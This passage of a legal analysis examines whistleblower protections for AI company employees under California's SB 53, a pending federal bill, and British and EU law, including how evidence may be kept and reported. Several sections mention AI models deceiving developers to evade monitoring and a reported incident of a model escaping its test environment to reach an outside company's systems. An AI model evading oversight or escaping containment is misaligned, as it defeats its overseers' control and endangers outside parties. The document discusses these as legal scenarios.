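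xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, in which he allegedly revealed training techniques for Grok 4. On 15 June Lin dismissed that too, without permission to amend again. She held that questions about a candidate's past work are a routine part of hiring, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's staff knew they were hearing xAI's trade secrets. And even if they were, Mondaq explains, OpenAI had only received the information, and a company doesn't "acquire" a secret under the DTSA by passively hearing it.

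xAI gave notice of an appeal in July 2026, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs the same day, according to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* in Bloomberg.

Lin's reasoning could also help people who receive evidence from an employee. A safety organisation has probably not acquired a trade secret merely by opening a file it did not request. It has much less protection if it asks for the file or passes on its contents. The person who volunteers the information still risks liability in either case, and Mondaq makes the same point about job candidates.

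Tishler adds that under California law, merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation, the legal term for stealing or misusing one. This is some comfort to an employee who still has a file she received properly at work. But if she moved it to a personal account, the company will say she acquired it improperly, and it can bring a claim under the contract either way.

### Leaving evidence with a lawyer

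The statute gives employees a good reason to hand evidence to a lawyer instead of keeping it at home. Not everyone can afford a lawyer, and many people aren't ready to act alone. Psst, a non-profit founded in 2024, tries to solve both problems with an encrypted online deposit box called the Safe. Time reported its launch on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

A depositor describes her concern in writing. She can ask to speak to one of Psst's lawyers immediately, free of charge and anonymously if she prefers, or leave the description in the Safe and hear from Psst only if someone else raises a similar concern. If someone does, and both people agree, Psst can put them in touch and its lawyers can advise them together. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab describes the infrastructure it built for this in *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*. The lab wanted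 depositors to be able to prove where they work without revealing who they are.

Psst still appears to be running. Its website invites deposits, and AIWI's directory entry, *Psst*, lists the service as free and available in the United States and Britain. It is small, though. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reported in August 2025 that Psst had five employees and a network of lawyers who work for free or for a share of any winnings.

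Psst warns people not to use a work device, a work network, or a personal phone with the employer's software on it. AIWI's guide to contacting Psst also tells them to leave documents and attachments out of the first message. This is sensible because the lawyers can then decide whether it is safe to receive a file before they have it.

A deposit that waits for a match has some legal weaknesses. The immunity covers a disclosure to an attorney only if its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation. Someone who asks Psst's lawyers to do nothing unless another person comes forward could still claim that purpose, but a company would dispute it and might point out that the Safe accepts concerns about merely unethical conduct and that Psst offers media advice. Attorney-client privilege is also easier to claim for someone who asked for legal advice from the start. An employee who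 wants the protection of section 1833(b) should therefore choose the immediate consultation before she discloses anything that might be a trade secret.

She can also lose the evidence while she waits. A deposit doesn't put the company on notice of a lawsuit, so messages in the chat thread keep expiring. It also isn't a report to the SEC and doesn't extend the 180-day deadline for a section 806 complaint. A second depositor may never appear, especially if only four people were in the channel. For someone who isn't ready to complain, a dated description in the Safe is still better than nothing, because it puts her account outside the company's systems. She should keep her own copy in case Psst closes.

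An ordinary employment lawyer can hold evidence in the same way and can also send a preservation letter. But a judge can still order the lawyer to hand over the documents, as in *Unum*, where the order applied to Loftus's lawyer as well as to Loftus. That order did help preserve Loftus's evidence, because the documents went to the court and Unum could not destroy them.

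## California's SB 53 and the federal AI whistleblower bill

Federal law gives immunity for disclosing a trade secret to a lawyer or an official, but only to someone who suspects a violation of law. Before 2026, a company that skipped a safety test often broke no law. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. A large developer that promises a test in its framework and then skips it now breaks California law, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

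This is probably the most useful part of the statute for the researcher whose team skipped the cyber test. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency or a superior, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. She would have to show only that she reasonably believed the company had broken its own framework, not that the model was dangerous. The company could answer that the framework never promised this test. She can prepare for that by saving the framework as it stood on the day of the release, along with the summary of risk assessments that a large developer must publish with each new model. Both are public, so keeping them breaches no agreement.

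These duties depend on size. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, found only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. There are probably more now, and SpaceX's purchase of xAI probably makes it a large developer too. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they used, so an employee may know better than outsiders whether the law applies to her employer.

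### Who may report a danger that breaks no law

SB 53 also added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code, which protect some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The sections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include the theft of model weights, a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

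LawAI thinks a court may have to decide how broadly to read the definition, which could include everyone who works on information security or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. Security engineers have a decent argument from the text that it covers them. For companies' own incident reports, a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The Labor Code's version also counts a theft that leads to property damage, which does not include a fall in the value of the company's shares.

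The researcher may already have some evidence that she is a covered employee. A frontier developer must either post a notice of these rights in the workplace or send one to every covered employee each year and have them acknowledge it. If the company sent her the yearly notice, she should keep it because it suggests the company thought the law covered her, though it is weak evidence if all staff received the same notice.

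A covered employee's report must concern a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
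- a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside this definition, however much damage it does. That would exclude Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, in which someone bypasses a model's safeguards and uses it to cripple critical infrastructure. It probably also excludes the researcher's concern, if the skipped test measured what a human hacker could do with the model.

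Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a covered concern to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) finds it unclear whether the law means the state or the federal Attorney General, and whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. The list does not include journalists, private safety groups, or the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' incident reports. However, any employee can report a violation of law to that office under the state's general whistleblower statute.

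SB 53 gives contractors little protection. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that a good lawyer might argue the law covers some contractors, but that legislators cut protection for outside evaluation organisations at the last minute. A developer can therefore use a confidentiality agreement to stop an outside tester from taking a concern to its board or a regulator.

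### Contracts, proof and remedies

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making these reports, or enter into a contract that prevents her from making a report protected by the general whistleblower statute. An employee could probably sue over the contract itself, because SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to a plaintiff who proves "a violation of this section", though the text doesn't state this right explicitly. By contrast, only the SEC can enforce its own similar rule. SB 53 does not rule out a clause that only forbids her to criticize the company in the press, because the press is not a permitted recipient.

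SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. An employee who works on a government project should have a lawyer check that contract before relying on the state law.

SB 53 sets the same burden of proof for retaliation cases as section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so an employee only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. To get a temporary order before trial, for example to stop a dismissal, she has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from reporting, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

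A judge will decide that request long before discovery produces the company's records, so the employee's own dated documents matter most at this stage. An order granting the request can't stop the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct, and a company that finds a downloaded test log on her laptop will argue that the download is such conduct.

It is less clear how much money she could recover. Luskin notes that SB 53 does not mention back pay or compensatory damages and does not forbid forced arbitration. Luskin adds that a dismissed employee may do better under an older California rule that lets people sue over dismissals that violate public policy. LawAI expects an employee who wins to receive damages, but criticizes the state penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial amount for a company with revenue above $500 million.

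### The internal channel as a dated record

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to run a process through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic risks and violations of the law. Each month, the developer must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

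Suppose the researcher files a report on 5 March, two days after the argument in the release channel. The chat thread disappears in early April. By the time the company dismisses her in September, it should have sent her at least five updates, and at least one quarterly briefing should have included her report. The chat system's deletion setting doesn't affect these records. Board papers tend to survive because companies need them to show that directors did their job.

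SB 53 does not require the company to put its updates in writing, keep them for a set period or give the employee a copy. As with any anonymous reporting line, she should keep a copy of her report, and she should ask for the updates in writing. If someone gives her an update by phone, she can write a note of it the same day. If no update comes, the company has broken the law, and her note of the missed date is evidence of that.

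Like a preservation letter, an employee's first report should name the chat channel and ask the company to save the messages in it, because they may be deleted before the company sends its first update. Naming a suspected violation of SB 53 in the report also makes it harder for the company to claim later that it could not foresee an investigation by the Attorney General.

A covered employee may file a report through the channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause to believe" what she reported. LawAI notes that she could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no retaliation claim. She can reduce this risk by stating in the report what she saw and when, so that she doesn't have to reconstruct her reasons if she is dismissed. LawAI also expects companies to be able to identify many anonymous reporters, and SB 53 does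 not forbid them to try. However, if only four people could have written a report, it is easier to persuade a jury that the manager guessed who did.

If the report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, but the wording doesn't clearly forbid the company from doing so.

### What SB 53 does for documents

The whistleblower sections protect "disclosing" information but do not mention keeping or copying documents. An employee's lawyer could point out that the legislature told courts to interpret the act liberally. No court appears to have decided whether the sections protect those acts as well, so a judge would probably turn to the reasoning in cases like Erhart's.

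SB 53 does require developers to preserve some evidence. A developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what it removed and why. An engineer who knows that a redacted passage contains a bad test result doesn't need to copy the original, because she can tell the Attorney General which passage to ask for. The rule does not cover chat messages or results that were never in a published document.

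Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, which should help an employee who needs to show that she gave an official a trade secret in confidence. The Attorney General may still pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor and federal or state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports, which should give the first public indication of how many employees have used the law.

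### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements, introduced a federal bill with five co-sponsors from both parties on 15 May 2025. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), numbered S. 1792, has no computing threshold and requires no minimum number of victims. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer who report one of the following:

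- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology

The first category does not include state law. If the bill passes, a breach of SB 53 would qualify only if it also broke a federal law or fell into another category.

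The employee could report to a supervisor, a colleague with power to act, a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. If she faced retaliation, she would have to complain first to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs.

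The federal bill borrows its procedure for Labor Department complaints from an aviation-safety law, which allows only 90 days. Unless Congress adds a longer period, a dismissed employee would probably have that long to file. The six-year time limit described in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies to the court stage.

Under the federal bill, no contract could waive these rights or force an employee into arbitration before she sought relief. But unlike SB 53, the bill does not prohibit companies from offering restrictive agreements. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would add a ban, modelled on the SEC's rule, on using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to impede reports. The group also wants protection for people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

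The federal bill does not mention confidential documents. It protects "any lawful act" done in providing information, the same phrase as in Dodd-Frank, and companies would again argue that taking files was not lawful. The bill also would not require an internal reporting channel, so it would not produce the monthly updates that SB 53 does.

### A model that could escape its test environment

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if an employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her.

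The answer depends on what she reported. The table gives the likely results for a large developer in California, assuming she had reasonable grounds for her belief and, where SB 53 requires it, was a covered employee.

| What she reports | Does SB 53 protect the report? | Would S. 1792? |
|---|---|---|
| The team skipped a containment check that the company's framework promises | Probably, whatever the size of the danger | Only if the danger is substantial and specific |
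| The model could break into one outside company's servers | Probably not, unless the company also broke SB 53 | Probably |
| The model could shut down a region's hospitals on its own | Probably | Probably |
| A hacker could direct the model to do the same | Probably not, unless the company also broke SB 53 | Probably |
| A contract tester reports any of these | Doubtful | Same as for an employee |

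Sayidali and colleagues write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold, which leaves out the first row. But a large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, so a missing containment check could well be a breach that any employee may report. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger when nobody has broken a law, so a report that cites a clause of the framework gives the office something to enforce.

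In the second row, the threshold is the obstacle. "Evading the control of its frontier developer" describes an escaping model exactly, but a break-in at one company is unlikely to kill people or cause $1 billion in damage. Luskin argues that SB 53 requires more than a good-faith belief, and she is right that the size of the harm is hard to estimate. The employee, however, needs only reasonable cause to believe in a risk that large, not proof of it, so she should write down how she reached her estimate, including which outside systems the model could reach and what depends on them.

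The federal bill protects reports about a company's failure to respond to a danger. If the engineer discovers the hole in the morning and writes to a senator that afternoon, the company can say it had no chance to respond. Her case would be stronger if she had a record showing that she told her manager on Monday, that the tests continued on Thursday, and that nobody had closed the hole. If she told her manager in disappearing messages, the memo she writes on Monday evening may be her only proof that she warned the company.

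### The case for a narrow law

Ganz and Koch mainly object that SB 53 puts the burden of warning the state on a small group of employees, who risk their careers by doing so, rather than on developers. Developers have to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, but they don't have to report the details of a particular danger or act on it until harm has occurred.

Keeping the group small has some advantages. LawAI accepts that staff who handle critical risks are likely to be the best judges of them, so their reports should be better informed. Officials who receive fewer reports can also examine each one more closely, which matters while the government has little AI expertise. Ganz and Koch report that every respondent to an AIWI survey of staff at frontier AI companies had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Such a uniform answer suggests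 a small sample, but it is consistent with the Attorney General's office having only recently announced that it would hire an AI expert.

A limited law may also be easier to pass. LawAI observed that some prominent opponents of SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor vetoed, approved of SB 53.

These arguments support limiting who may report more than they support the threshold of 50 victims. If only specialists may report a danger, the state has less reason to make them show that the danger could hurt so many people. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet it. Deaths that one model causes at different times and through different channels might also not be counted together, because the law requires a single incident.

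"Substantial and specific danger" is vaguer, and companies will complain that they can't predict what it covers. But federal employees have worked under that standard for decades, so judges have past decisions to guide them.

### The bill in Congress

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two organisations wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026, with the bill still pending, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them.

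In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The attempt evidently failed, since Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. The defence bill was not finished at the start of December. Most of the argument over it concerned exports of AI chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

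This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. The whistleblower bill's sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in AI legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain, because a Republican president will still have to sign it. As of early December 2026, AI employees have no federal whistleblower law written for their industry.

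A second proposal, the Great American AI Act, could weaken employees' protection under state law, though it contains its own whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft on 4 June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues say that Grassley's bill, the defence amendment and, "to an extent", the draft protect reasonable beliefs and reports made inside or outside the company, and bar forced arbitration. They consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals.

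The draft would also override state laws on how companies build AI models, for a period of three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's office said this would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Even if SB 53's whistleblower sections survived, employees could lose the easier way to use them, because companies would have no state framework rules left to break. California's general whistleblower statute also protects reports of federal violations, so new federal rules could fill some of that gap.

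The authors later split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules for the most advanced models in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November, Trahan was rewriting that bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under Trahan's version, California's employees might keep most of what SB 53 gives them.

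### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also have frontier-AI laws, but it is unclear whether either adds whistleblower protection. Employees there depend less on such a provision, because both states' general whistleblower laws already protect employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. LawAI notes that New York's law covers contractors and a risk of significant harm to even one person. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state with this kind of protection.

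An engineer in New York could therefore warn a state agency that a model might escape, without having to estimate how many people it would kill. The draft federal override would probably not affect that right, since it targeted laws on building AI models and exempted several kinds of general law.

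## British and European rules on how evidence was obtained

American judges still decide case by case whether an employee may keep a company document, but many AI lab employees work under other rules. Google DeepMind is based in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there and in Dublin. British law protects a broad range of warnings but does little for an employee who breaks rules to gather proof. European Union law covers fewer kinds of warning but removes most liability for how an employee got the evidence.

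### Warnings that British law protects

Britain's main whistleblowing rules are in the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Parliament added them through the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* after a series of scandals and disasters. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), staff had often known of serious irregularities but had been afraid to speak out.

A report qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The list in the FCA's *Protected disclosure*, a handbook entry from Britain's financial regulator, includes crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and danger to an individual's health or safety. Because danger is listed separately from legal breaches, the researcher could report a hazardous model even if no law required the test her team skipped. Danger to one person is enough, whereas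 SB 53 requires a risk to more than 50. The Act also covers information that someone is deliberately concealing one of these problems, so if a manager moves discussion of a failed test to disappearing messages to hide it, the researcher may have a second thing to report.

The Act covers dangers that exist or are likely to arise. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not, which causes some difficulty because many AI safety concerns are about improbable but very bad outcomes. An employee's lawyer could answer that exposing people to a serious risk already endangers them, even if harm is improbable.

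The legal obligation can be one under foreign law, so a Google DeepMind engineer in London who learns that the company has ignored its framework under California's SB 53 can report that as a breach.

She can tell her employer, or a lawyer "in the course of obtaining legal advice" (*Employment Rights Act 1996*), without meeting any further conditions. The next easiest option is a regulator on a government list. To tell anyone else, such as a journalist or a safety organisation, she must act reasonably and not for personal gain, and she generally needs a reason for going outside these channels. One accepted reason is a reasonable belief that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence, but it applies only if no regulator on the list covers the problem. A manager's habit of shortening deletion timers would support that belief.

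Section 43J makes a contract term void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. It applies to exit agreements as well as employment contracts. If OpenAI had given its old exit terms to a London employee, she could have signed them and still reported a danger to a regulator. She could also have relied on the section herself in court, unlike the SEC's rule. But a clause that forbids staff to send files to personal accounts doesn't stop them from reporting a danger, so a British court would probably still enforce it.

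### The teacher who broke into the school network

Michael Evans taught IT at Bolton School and believed that pupils could hack into the staff section of its new network. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Unfair dismissal and protected disclosure*, he told his head of department what he planned to do, broke in, and told the headmaster afterwards. A third party helped him decrypt passwords, and he disabled some service accounts from a pupil's computer. The school gave him a formal written warning. He lost an internal appeal, resigned, and claimed that the school had punished him for whistleblowing.

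An employment tribunal agreed with him, treating the break-in as part of his disclosure, though it found him a quarter to blame. The Employment Appeal Tribunal treated the break-in and the disclosure separately. It accepted that Evans had made a protected disclosure when he told the school its network was insecure, because he reasonably believed the school was breaching its data protection duties. But it found that the school had disciplined him for disrupting the network without authority, even though he had obtained some form of permission.

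In a short Court of Appeal decision, *Bolton School v Evans*, Lord Justice Sedley gave Evans permission to appeal further. He observed that employers who dismiss whistleblowers will usually believe they are dismissing them for misconduct. He thought the purpose and effectiveness of the 1998 Act might therefore be at stake.

Three other judges rejected the appeal in November 2006. Evans had argued that the court should look at the "entire disclosure transaction", according to Daniel Barnett Employment Law's *When is disclosure not disclosure* (2006). Lord Justice Buxton replied that Parliament had used the common word "disclosure" without giving it a special meaning. The word covered telling the headmaster but not breaking in. The digest *Bolton School v Evans CA 15 Nov 2006* quotes his conclusion that the school gave the warning "for Mr Evans's irresponsible conduct, and not for telling his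 employers" about the weakness.

The ruling is easier to defend because a British whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief, so Evans could have reported the weakness without demonstrating it. Sedley's worry is still serious, since a school or a company can easily ignore a suspicion that comes without evidence. Under the ruling, an AI lab engineer who thinks a model could escape its test environment should report her reasons, and she risks her job if she lets it out to prove the point. A red-teamer has more freedom because attacking models is her work, but probably only within her assigned task.

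Later cases show that British tribunals can judge an employee's related actions separately. A council employee in Greenwich wrote to the data protection regulator and then telephoned it against the council's instructions. Employment Cases Update's *Barton v Royal Borough of Greenwich UKEAT/0041/14/DXA* reports that the call was not a protected disclosure, because he gave no information in it and the appeal tribunal would not treat it as part of his earlier report. Anyone who follows up with a regulator should therefore repeat the facts each time.

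In *Kong v Gulf International Bank (UK) Ltd* (2022), reported by ICLR, an employee raised a problem with a compliance document. The bank's head of legal complained that Kong had questioned her professional integrity, and senior officials dismissed Kong. The Court of Appeal accepted that they dismissed her because of her conduct towards the head of legal and not because of her disclosure, although the dismissal was unfair on ordinary grounds. This gives the researcher a good reason to write about the missing test and not her manager's character.

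### Copying under British law

The same reasoning applies to copied files. A company can accept that the researcher's report was protected and still dismiss her for emailing the test log home. If she claims the real reason was whistleblowing, she has to show that her report was the only or main reason. Under most of the American laws that protect whistleblowers at AI companies, it is enough that the report contributed to the dismissal.

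British judges have also been unsympathetic to self-help discovery. In *Brandeaux Advisers v Chadwick* (2010), the High Court held that a possible dispute with an employer did not justify sending a lot of confidential material to a private email account, because an employee can obtain relevant documents through the court process. Like the American version, this argument works badly for messages that a company deletes before anyone sues.

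In ordinary unfair-dismissal claims, tribunals look mainly at whether the employer acted reasonably. Local Government Lawyer's *Sacking of teacher for accessing information on trans child not unfair dismissal* describes a teacher who repeatedly opened a pupil's safeguarding records and transcribed them to her own computer. The judge found that the council had reasonable grounds to believe she had committed misconduct. An employer can meet that standard without showing that the employee did not need the material, a question American courts often consider.

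A dismissed whistleblower in Britain can ask a tribunal to keep her contract running until the full hearing, but she has to apply within seven days. As with a temporary order under SB 53, her case at that stage would rest mainly on her own dated documents.

### The European rule on acquiring information

The EU's general whistleblowing law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through work. Unlike British law, it has no category for danger, so it does not cover reports about a risky model that breaks no EU rule. It does cover reports of conduct that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Britain left the EU before the December 2021 deadline for applying the directive.

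Under Article 21(3), people who report a breach "shall not incur liability" for acquiring or accessing the information they report, unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence". In that case, national law governs their criminal liability.

The recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, give examples of when an employee keeps her immunity. She keeps it if she copies documents she may lawfully see or takes them off the premises, even if her contract calls them company property. She can also keep it if she reads a co-worker's emails, opens files she doesn't normally use, or enters rooms she doesn't normally visit. The recitals leave crimes such as physical trespassing and hacking to national law. By that standard, O'Day would not have lost protection merely for searching his supervisor's desk, provided the search was not a crime.

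The main uncertainty is what counts as a crime, which varies by country. Reading a colleague's email is one of the recital's examples of protected conduct, yet some member states can prosecute it as a breach of the secrecy of correspondence. In 2022, France went further than the directive by exempting whistleblowers from criminal liability for taking documents whose contents they had learned lawfully. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings also bind Britain, held that a criminal fine of €1,000 violated the freedom of expression of an accounting-firm employee who had given clients' tax documents to a journalist.

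Evans might have done better under the directive, because the recitals extend the immunity to "labour-related" liability, which could include a formal warning. But a prosecutor might have treated the break-in as hacking. He also arguably didn't need to disable accounts to reveal the weakness, and Article 21(4) leaves unnecessary acts to ordinary law.

Article 21(7) protects a whistleblower from lawsuits over trade secrets, breach of secrecy, copyright, data protection and defamation if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her report was necessary to reveal the breach. She can rely on this protection to ask the court to dismiss the case, and under the recitals the company should have to prove that she did not meet the conditions. Timothy Loftus, the Unum director who gave documents to his lawyer, had no such help when the American judge refused to dismiss the claims against him.

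The protection covers reports made inside the company or to an authority. It covers public disclosure only in some circumstances, such as when an authority has not acted in time or the public is in imminent danger. The US trade-secret immunity, by contrast, covers only disclosures to lawyers and officials. Employees can't sign away their rights under the directive, but the directive does not override the rules on classified information or legal privilege.

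### Reports that a company must record

Under Article 18, companies and authorities must "keep records of every report received". If the researcher asks for a meeting to make her report, the company must, with her consent, keep a complete record of the meeting and let her check, correct and sign the minutes. A company with 50 or more workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement.

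It is unclear whether a chat message to a manager counts as a report. The directive defines "report" broadly, but its provisions on internal reports are built around the formal channel, so reporting there is safer. The company doesn't have to save the messages an employee is reporting about, but if she quotes her manager's words and gives the chat channel and time, the company's record of her report will preserve them after the thread expires. A company may store reports only as long as "necessary and proportionate", and German law generally requires deletion three years after the procedure ends.

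A dated acknowledgment is especially valuable because, under Article 21(5), a court must presume retaliation once an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered a detriment. The employer then has to prove that it had justified grounds. Ganz and Koch's proposed presumption for American AI workers would last only 90 days after the report.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

Until this summer, the directive covered AI problems only if they also fell under other rules, such as those on product safety or data protection. Koivula and Koch write in a guide on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website that the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, started enforcing the Act that day, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act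 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

If the researcher had worked in Dublin, her objection on 3 March would have come five months too early to count as a report under the AI Act, but she could have repeated it through the formal channel in August, before her dismissal in September. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing, so skipping a cyber test may well be a breach. Koivula and Koch warn that it is unclear whether risks from a model used only inside the company would qualify. If they don't, that could exclude some of the most serious cases, since the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems escaped during an internal evaluation.

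Employees can also report directly to the AI Office, which opened a reporting channel in late November 2025. The channel is meant for people with a professional connection to a model provider, including contractors and shareholders (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can stay anonymous, write in any EU language, upload documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The company's deletion settings can't delete the uploaded copies. The office also has a separate complaints tool, but people who use it have to identify themselves (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

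The channel opened eight months before the legal protection began. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that the Commission acknowledged the gap, which left early users exposed to retaliation unless another part of the directive covered them. The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used the channel, and no publicly known enforcement case has started there.

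Google DeepMind's London staff could probably use the channel too, since Google offers its models in the EU. But unless they have an EU employment contract, they would have to rely on British law for protection. The AI Office is unlikely to be on Britain's list of regulators, so staff who report to it would probably have to meet the stricter conditions for telling an outsider.

### Holding a copy in Dublin, London or San Francisco

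Ruth and Daniel, the engineers who copied evidence of two missing tests, would face different risks in each place. If the AI Act required both tests and the engineers worked in Dublin, Ruth could send her two-page summary to the AI Office, and the company should lose a claim over how she got it or over any trade secret in it. She would not have to persuade a judge, under a list of factors, that she chose her documents well. She would still need reasonable grounds to think the report was necessary, and the company might argue that describing the summary would have been enough.

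Daniel's 9,000 files are a harder case. The immunity covers only information he reports, and the recitals exclude "superfluous information" that he had no reason to think necessary. If he sends the AI Office only the summary, taking the other files remains an ordinary breach of contract, but if he sends all of them, he has to justify each one.

In London, both could make a protected report about the missing tests, but the company could still discipline both for the copying. Having copied only a small selection would help Ruth argue that dismissing her was unreasonable. In San Francisco, she would have a better chance of justifying the copying itself, but she couldn't know beforehand whether a judge would accept her reasons.

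The European rule may not protect an employee before she reports. It covers acquiring information "which is reported or publicly disclosed", and giving a file to one's own lawyer may not count as either, whereas the US trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to lawyers. An employee in Dublin who copies a test log and keeps it for months while she decides what to do may have no immunity if the company finds it first. She should get legal advice before she copies the log, so that she can report soon afterwards.
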